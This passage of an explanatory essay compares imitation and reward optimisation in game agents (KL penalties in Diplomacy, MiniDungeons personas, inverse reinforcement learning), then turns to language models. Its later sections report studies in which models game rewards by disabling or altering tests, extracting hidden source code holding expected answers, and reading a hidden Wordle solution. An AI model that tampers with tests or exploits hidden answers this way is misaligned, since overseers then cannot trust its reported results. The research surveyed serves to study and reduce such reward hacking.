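| $\beta = 0.5$ | 2% | 2% | 96% | 4.85 | 4.27 |

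The exploit takes over quickly as $\beta$ falls because $\beta$ is in an exponent. The exploit earns 4 more than the first action, so its probability relative to that action's grows by a factor of $e^{4/\beta}$. This factor is 7 at $\beta = 2$, 55 at $\beta = 1$ and almost 3,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. A designer who lowers $\beta$ a little to get more reward may therefore get much more of the exploit than expected.

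An action that the clone never takes has $p(a) = 0$ and stays at zero, whatever its reward. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, though. If the clone gave the exploit a probability of one in a million and the second action the rest of its share, the exploit's probability after optimisation would be only 0.25 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$, but 86 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$.

The formula does not distinguish between a brilliant move that the demonstrator rarely found and an exploit with the same reward and cloned probability. A strong penalty therefore prevents some of the improvement the designer wanted. It also does little to preserve rare habits. If the clone pauses 1 per cent of the time in some state, a policy that never pauses there but keeps its other actions in the same proportions has a divergence of only $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$.

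The penalty also depends on the quality of the clone, because it pulls the policy towards the clone's choices even in states that the recordings do not cover. If a Mario clone keeps running into a wall, the penalty would discourage the optimised policy from jumping.

### Strong and human-like play in Diplomacy

The best evidence that this penalty works comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players choose their moves at the same time and need one another's support to make progress. In the *no-press* version they cannot talk, so they must infer from the moves who is cooperating.

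Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, which adds the penalty to a search during play. It uses neither evolution nor any further training of the clone. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 of each player's most likely actions from a clone of human play. It then repeatedly adjusts all the players' policies in response to one another, setting

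$$q(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \ln p(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ so far and $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero. When $\kappa$ reaches zero, this is the optimum derived above, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone, and its score against six copies of the clone was 1.4 times as high as the clone's own. With a milder penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5 per cent more than searches without a penalty and was about 6 per cent better at predicting human moves.

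The searches without a penalty also chose only from the clone's 30 most likely actions, yet they predicted human actions much less accurately than the clone did. Limiting a policy to human-like options is therefore not enough to make its choices human-like, which is a reason to be cautious about limits like those in UT^2.

Jacob and colleagues also proved that the divergence from the clone is at most $D/\lambda$ in the long run, where $D$ is an upper bound on the reward. Diplomacy scores go up to 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 10. Within that bound, the program could always play a move that the clone would choose once in 22,000 times. The measured accuracy is therefore much better evidence of resemblance than the bound.

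They found a similar effect in chess and Go, where the usual tree search already includes a pull towards the policy that guides it. The Maia network for players rated 1900 matched 53.2 per cent of their moves without search, 54.3 per cent with search and a fairly strong pull, and 52.4 per cent with search and a weak pull. In Go, the corresponding figures for a network trained to imitate professional players were 57.8, 58.5 and 57.1 per cent. The original Maia study used the settings of a standard engine, which helps to explain why it found that search made the network less human-like.

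Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, used gradient-based reinforcement learning in games against itself, with a fixed clone of human play as the anchor. They drew $\lambda$ at random for each simulated player, to represent people who follow usual play more or less closely. Diplodocus-High trained with values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

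The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one bot and six humans, who did not know which player was the bot. An equal share of the points would be 14.3 per cent.

| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score | Elo rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Divergence penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Divergence penalty, weaker for some players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
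| BRBot | Learned to beat the clone | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Each margin is one standard error, calculated from 50 games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. The large gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more convincing.

DNVI, an agent that started from a clone but trained without a penalty, is the closest counterpart to a sequential hybrid. It did not play in the tournament, but in games among a mixed group of programs it scored 15 per cent, compared with 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus. Its predictions of human moves also became less accurate as training went on, even though it had started from a clone, while those of Diplodocus-High stayed accurate.

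The penalty had little direct influence on the moves Diplodocus played. After the first turn, the agent chose its own action with $\lambda = 0.0001$. At that value, the formula for the optimum multiplies an action's relative probability by $e^{100}$ if the action is worth one percentage point more of the score. The larger values of $\lambda$ affected what the agent learned and how it expected other players to act. On the first turn, the agent used $\lambda = 0.01$, which made its openings more varied and more like those of humans.

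Diplomacy is also unusually well suited to this kind of anchor. An agent that ignores human conventions loses potential allies, so playing like a human helps it score. In a single-player platform game, Mario gains nothing by copying the demonstrator's hesitation before a jump, and a penalty strong enough to preserve that hesitation would probably lower the score.

### What an evolutionary version would have to measure

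An evolutionary algorithm could select candidates by their average reward minus $\beta$ times their divergence from the clone. This would need no gradients, only the clone's action probabilities in every state a candidate visits. Running a frozen copy of the clone alongside each candidate would provide these probabilities, which roughly doubles the network computation but needs no extra games. Distance between the weights would be a poor substitute for the divergence, because large changes in weights can leave behaviour almost unchanged.

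For a candidate that plays $T$ steps, with $q$ for its own probabilities and $p$ for the clone's, the average divergence is

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a q(a \mid s_t)\ln\frac{q(a \mid s_t)}{p(a \mid s_t)}.$$

Many evolved policies always choose a single action in each state. The inner sum then reduces to $-\ln p(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the cloning loss with the roles reversed, and it grows as the clone's probability for the candidate's action falls. Even a candidate that always chose the clone's most probable action would receive a penalty wherever the clone spread its probability over several actions. To preserve a demonstrator's variety, the evolving networks would have to output probabilities and sample actions from them.

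The designer could instead measure the divergence on the recorded states, which takes less computation and tests every candidate on the same states. But the fitness, like action agreement, would then miss behaviour outside those states, and exploits are likely to occur in states the demonstrator never reached.

Averaging over steps can hide an exploit too. Suppose a candidate plays exactly like a clone that spreads its choices, except at five steps in a game of 500, when it takes actions to which the clone gives a probability of one in a thousand. Each of these steps has a divergence of about 6.9, but the average over the game is only 0.07. Summing the divergences avoids this dilution but penalises longer games more, so a candidate could reduce its penalty by dying early. Recording the largest single-step divergence as well as the average would reveal the unusual actions.

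## What demonstrations and fitness functions leave unspecified

A designer who combines imitation with evolution often wants something that is hard to specify, such as an opponent that plays well and still feels like a particular person. Similarity to recorded play and the fitness score are both *proxy objectives*, measurable quantities that an algorithm optimises in place of that aim. Recordings show what a player did but not why, and a fitness score measures results regardless of how the player achieved them. Combining the two helps only if each supplies something the other lacks.

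The MiniDungeons experiments compare these two sources of information directly, because the researchers evolved the same small network from recordings and from designers' objectives.

### Personas and clones in MiniDungeons

Holmgård and colleagues collected 380 recordings from 38 anonymous people, who each played ten levels online. A player starts every level with 40 hit points, loses 5 to 14 in each fight and regains up to 10 from a potion, while treasure only adds to a counter.

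The network has 63 weights. Its inputs are the player's hit points and seven distances, such as those to the nearest treasure and to the nearest treasure the player can reach without a fight. The output with the highest value determines what the agent heads for next. Every agent evolved in a population of 100 over 100 generations.

The researchers wrote objectives for five *personas* by imagining different types of player. The Treasure Collector earns up to 1 point for collecting treasure and 0.5 for reaching the exit, and loses 0.01 per step. The Monster Killer earns up to 1 point for fights instead of treasure. The Survivalist loses a point for dying. The Exit and Runner personas earn points only for leaving the level, and the Runner loses twice as many points per step.

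Holmgård and colleagues evolved other agents to match individual players, training each agent on nine of a player's levels and testing it on the tenth. Its fitness was action agreement, tactical agreement (whether it next goes to the same monster, potion, treasure or exit as the player) or strategic agreement (whether its totals for the level match the player's). They call all of these agents clones, although only those selected for action agreement are clones in the strict sense, since the other two measures require the agent to play. To find out how closely the network could fit a recording at best, they evolved a third group, training and testing each agent on the same single recording.

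| Agents | Selected for | Action agreement | Tactical agreement | Strategic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five personas | designers' objectives | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Clones | action agreement | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Clones | tactical agreement | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Clones | strategic agreement | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Single-level agents | action agreement | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
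| Single-level agents | tactical agreement | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Single-level agents | strategic agreement | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that personas represent players about as well as clones do. *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling*, an earlier paper from the same project by Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues, reported the same averages for actions (0.75 and 0.77) and tactics (0.62 and 0.66), but described the clones as better at tactics. The 0.04 gap in tactics could support either description.

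The comparison is biased towards the personas. After seeing each recording, the researchers used whichever of the five personas matched it best on each measure, while each clone had only one chance to match. Choosing the best of five raises the personas' average even if none of them models the player well.

For action agreement, this advantage is tiny. Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues found in *Evolving Personas for Player Decision Modeling* that the Treasure Collector alone agreed with 74 per cent of players' actions on levels it had not trained on, so choosing among five personas adds about one point. The choice may matter much more for strategic agreement, because the Treasure Collector was the best match for 326 of the 380 recordings on actions but only 221 on strategy. The researchers give no strategic figure for any single persona, so the personas' lead of 0.77 to 0.72 could come entirely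 from the choice.

In *Evolving Personas*, a baseline of random legal moves matches 43 per cent of human actions, and a hand-written program that walks to the nearest treasure matches 71 per cent. A clone evolved separately for each player gains only 6 percentage points over that program and 3 over a single persona used for everyone.

So most players collected treasure, as the designers had guessed. This finding is much weaker than the claim that five personas capture the styles of 38 people. Testing a clone evolved from everyone's recordings together would have shown how much of the clones' accuracy came from fitting each player individually, but the researchers did not do this.

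The recordings may also contain more information than these clones learned from them. Single-level agents selected for tactical agreement scored 0.84 on action agreement, while those selected for action agreement scored only 0.81, so the algorithm had evidently not found the best weights for action agreement.

### What a recording leaves open

The recordings show that players collected treasure, but not under what conditions they would stop. Every level began with full health, even if the player had died on the previous one, and Holmgård and colleagues suggest that this made the risk seem low. The same people might leave treasure alone in a game where injuries carried over between levels, but a clone trained on these recordings would not have learned to do so.

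Recordings also mix intended behaviour with mistakes. All 38 people were new to the game and did not know how much damage monsters do. If the damage from each fight is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 14, three fights without a potion kill a player at full health 1 per cent of the time, and four fights kill 40 per cent of the time. A recording that ends in the fourth fight looks the same whether the player misjudged the danger, accepted the gamble or did not care. In all three cases, the strategic measure rewards an agent for dying on the level where the human died.

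The demonstrator may also have acted on information that the agent does not receive. The players saw the whole map, but the network receives only the distance to the nearest item of each kind. Suppose a player ignores a treasure three steps away because four others lie close together further on. Elsewhere, the eight input values are the same but there is no such cluster, so the player takes the nearest treasure. No setting of the weights can reproduce both choices, however many recordings the designer collects.

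A recording also does not specify what the player would do in situations it does not contain. Agents selected for tactical agreement scored 0.86 on the level they trained on, while clones selected in the same way scored 0.65 on a new level. This is partly because a clone has to fit nine recordings with the same 63 weights, and probably also because a player's choices on nine levels do not determine what that player would do on a tenth.

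### What a score leaves open

The Treasure Collector's objective has no term for monsters. In one example, the agent visited mostly the same parts of the level as the player but fought several monsters that the player had avoided. Dying also has no direct penalty, though the agent loses any later rewards. In *Evolving Personas*, the Treasure Collector that had trained on other levels died in 93 of 200 test games.

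An objective can even make it sensible to do nothing. An earlier Survivalist, trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that does not use evolution, earned 0.5 for reaching the exit and lost 1 for dying. When monsters blocked its path, it sometimes stopped moving. If the chance of dying on the way to the exit is $p$, going on earns an average of

$$0.5(1-p) - p = 0.5 - 1.5p.$$

This is negative when $p$ is greater than a third, whereas standing still earns zero. A person who wanted to survive MiniDungeons would presumably also want to finish the level.

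The evolved Survivalist fought its way through when it had no other route. Its designers had programmed it to take the risky path to the exit in that case, so the improvement came at least partly from their design.

Two agents with nearly the same objective can also play quite differently. When Holmgård and colleagues compared each Q-learning persona with its evolved counterpart in the states that human players had reached, the two chose the same action in only 63 to 72 per cent of those states. The penalties per step differed slightly, but much of the behaviour must have come from the training method and the form of the policy.

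### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A designer might try to recover the missing reasons from the recordings using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that there are a great many.

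Suppose the reward $R$ depends only on the state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Let $P$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and let $P_a$ contain the same probabilities for a player who always takes action $a$. The value of following the observed policy from each state is $V = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average:

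$$(P - P_a)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Any demonstrated play is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, because then nothing the player does matters. If the play is optimal under two reward functions, it is also optimal under any sum of positive multiples of them. A complete record of optimal play therefore rules out some rewards but always leaves more than one.

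Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The ambiguity causes problems when several reward functions fit the observed behaviour for different reasons.

If a treasure lies behind a monster in a dead end, and the detour costs four steps at 0.01 each, a player should go in whenever $m + t > 0.04$, where $m$ is the value of the fight and $t$ is the value of the treasure. A player who loves treasure ($m=0$, $t=1$), one who loves fighting ($m=1$, $t=0$), and one who dislikes fighting but wants the treasure enough to do it ($m=-0.5$, $t=1$) would all go in. If the monster and the treasure are in separate dead ends, the second player visits only the monster and the others visit only the treasure. A third level, with a monster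 on the shortest path to the exit and a slightly longer way round, would distinguish the first player from the third.

Watching the same player in different settings helps identify the player's reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that behaviour in a single task can never identify the reward. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every task, they can differ only by a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two settings can be enough if they differ in the right way and the player chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. The proof assumes that the observer knows the player's policies exactly, and small errors in estimating a policy from recordings can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

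Inverse reinforcement learning depends on an assumption about how people turn what they want into actions. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the task as inferring a reward from a policy that was computed from that reward. If the algorithm treats a novice who dies in the fourth fight as an expert, it may infer that the novice did not mind dying.

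The exact reward is often unnecessary. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any reward with the right optimal policies is enough for computing an optimal policy. On the level with the guarded treasure, a designer could use any of the three players' rewards. But designers usually optimise a policy to make it do something the demonstrator did not do, or to cope with new levels, and then the choice of reward matters.

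Holmgård and colleagues suggest evolving the personas' point values until their play matches the recordings, which would be a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that when Ng and Russell had only sampled play to learn from, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, much like a persona's objective. The evolved point values would still be ambiguous, but a designer could read them and correct an implausible one, which is much harder to do with a clone's weights.

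### The same two stages in language models

Like a sequential hybrid, a language model first learns by imitation and is then optimised for a reward, though usually not by evolution. Researchers have studied the effects of flawed rewards much more in language models than in evolved game players.

An early study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2022 measured the effect under controlled conditions, using a large model's ratings in place of human judgement and training smaller models to reproduce them. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the large model's rating of its output rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's kept rising. Developers now also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, but a test can be as imperfect a proxy as a rating.

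These experiments bear on three claims about hybrids of imitation and evolution. The first is that two proxies, demonstrations and a fitness function, constrain a policy better than one. The second is that imitation limits exploitation only where the cloned policy gives exploits a low probability. The third is that weighing resemblance to the demonstrations against score requires deciding what the policy is for.

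### Two proxies against one

Using two proxies, resemblance to human play and score, can catch more bad policies than using one because they tend to miss different policies. A policy that exploits a bug to raise its score usually plays unlike any human, and a clone that keeps running into a wall scores badly. If each test misses 10 per cent of bad policies and the misses are independent, only 1 per cent pass both tests, but if both tests miss the same policies, 10 per cent still pass.

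However, an optimiser looks for the highest-scoring policy rather than picking one at random, and that policy may be in the remaining 1 per cent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested this with a reward that a model could exploit in three ways. When the researchers blocked two of them without telling the model, its hacking concentrated on the third.

In another test, the researchers switched to a correct reward for 80 training steps, and hacking fell to 3 per cent. After they restored the flawed reward, hacking reached 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the start of the original training. The correct reward had suppressed the behaviour without removing what the model had learned about it.

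This is a serious objection to relying on a second proxy, but the experiment did not combine a score with resemblance. All three exploits were flaws in a single reward. Blocking an exploit works only if somebody knows about it, and the same is true of the penalties for hacking that *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adds to a reward for correct answers. A resemblance measure can penalise an exploit that nobody foresaw, if the exploit changes something the measure covers.

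Combining demonstrations with a fitness function does not help where both proxies leave the same gap. If a designer evolves a racing driver from recordings of people driving alone and selects for lap time, neither proxy covers how to treat an opponent. The evolved driver might ram other cars without slowing its laps or departing from the recordings. A second proxy is therefore most useful if the designer picks it to cover what the first one misses.

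### When imitation limits exploitation

A divergence penalty protects best against exploits that the clone would rarely use. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the demonstrations contain a few exploits. In each puzzle, a language model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by altering either file.

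The researchers first trained eight models on these puzzles with gradient-based reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other six on 15,599 solutions produced by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions involved cheating. The researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, which does not remove successful cheats.

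The newly trained models still almost never cheated. But when the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning, several began to cheat, and one with 7 billion weights ended up cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles, almost always by disabling the test. One of the models that had discovered cheating without demonstrations changed the puzzle's target instead, which suggests that the demonstrations had taught a particular method.

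Other results from the same study are evidence against a simple link between the starting probability and the outcome. Two models learned to cheat without any cheating demonstrations, while a Llama model with 8 billion weights rarely cheated despite seeing the same solutions as the others.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides stronger evidence from 325 training runs on programming problems. It records when cheating first appeared in at least half of a model's answers. Models that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing. For example, moving from easy problems to hard ones made cheating worse. The timing also differed between runs with identical settings.

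The arithmetic of the garrison example also explains why the starting probability matters less than one might expect. If selection multiplies the odds of an exploit by $g$ in each generation, an exploit that starts with probability $p$ reaches one half after

$$t = \frac{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{\ln g}$$

generations. When $g = 1.2$, this takes 25 generations from 1 per cent and 76 from one in a million. The second exploit is 10,000 times rarer but takes only three times as long. A change in $g$ can reverse the order. At $g = 1.5$ the one-in-a-million exploit needs 34 generations, while at $g = 1.05$ the exploit that starts at 1 per cent needs 94.

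The value of $g$ depends on how much the exploit gains over honest play and on how the algorithm selects. According to work cited in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the exploit an agent adopts depends on how complicated honest and dishonest strategies are and on how well the agent can search. This would help explain why some models in *Countdown-Code* kept solving the puzzles.

The formula applies only once an exploit has occurred, and a rarer exploit tends to take longer to occur. If candidates make 100,000 decisions in total, each with a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the exploit, it occurs in about 10 per cent of such experiments. Starting with a clone that almost never uses an exploit may therefore delay it beyond the end of a short run. In a long run, the designer needs an anchor that stays in force during optimisation.

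### Weighing resemblance against score

Suppose one policy wins 60 per cent of its games and matches 50 per cent of a player's actions, while another wins 50 per cent and matches 60 per cent. A tournament organiser would choose the first, and someone training to play against that player would choose the second. More accurate measurements would not resolve their disagreement, because they want the policy for different purposes.

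Researchers can easily decide how to balance task performance against imitation without discussing it. In *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues (2023) trained game-testing agents at Electronic Arts by gradient-based reinforcement learning. The reward was a weighted sum of a task reward for reaching a goal and a style reward for resembling human demonstrations, and they set both weights to 1. Equal weights don't necessarily give the two rewards equal influence, because the balance also depends on the scale of each reward.

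One objection, from inverse reinforcement learning, is that the designer may not need to set the balance between goals. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an expert as someone trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features. An expert driver knows how to balance speed against safety, even if nobody can write down the weights, so an algorithm can learn that balance from the driving.

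This works for trade-offs that the demonstrator makes. But a driver's late braking does not show whether the designer wants to keep it or improve on it. The driver never had to choose between driving well and driving like himself, so his driving cannot tell us how to weigh the two.

A designer may also avoid the decision if the two goals do not conflict. Ahlberg and colleagues trained a racing agent on a careful and a reckless style, which they could blend by changing two inputs. They report that changing the style did not reduce the agent's general performance. However, the agent only had to reach a goal, which it could do in either style. If it had been racing against a clock, the careful style would probably have slowed it down.

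Measuring what an optimised model can do requires the same judgement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

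| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, partly because there is too little data. Leaving out the cheating removes every attempt at several long tasks. But even with more data, the first and third figures would not agree. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do the work as asked. Someone studying how well the model can find weaknesses in a test would count some of the same attempts as successes.

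### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

A clone of a Mario player imitates one person, whose habits the designer may want to keep. Language models learn from text by a vast number of people, and developers usually want a model to be more helpful and accurate than typical text. Researchers who study reward hacking therefore ask whether a model did the task, which is sometimes easy to check. For example, a program can exactly verify answers to the puzzles in *Countdown-Code*. There is no comparable test for whether an evolved policy has kept a person's style.

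Recordings of ten people playing Super Mario contain only what those people did, so they are unlikely to include an obscure bug. By contrast, the human-written text used to train a language model includes discussions of bugs, tests and ways to get round them, so the model may have learned about a kind of exploit before reinforcement learning begins, even if its training examples for the task contain no exploits.

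On the other hand, a developer can give a language model instructions, whereas the Mario network has no input for a rule such as "do not exploit bugs". Instructions are not always enough, since METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows. But METR believes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, which gives developers another means of control.

Language models can also pick up an exploit while they are in use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games and access to a hidden copy of the solution. Three of the five models used the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover it, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, although its weights did not change during the games. A game network without memory can adopt a new exploit only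 through further evolution, so a designer who stops evolution and tests the final policy thoroughly has less reason to expect new exploits later.
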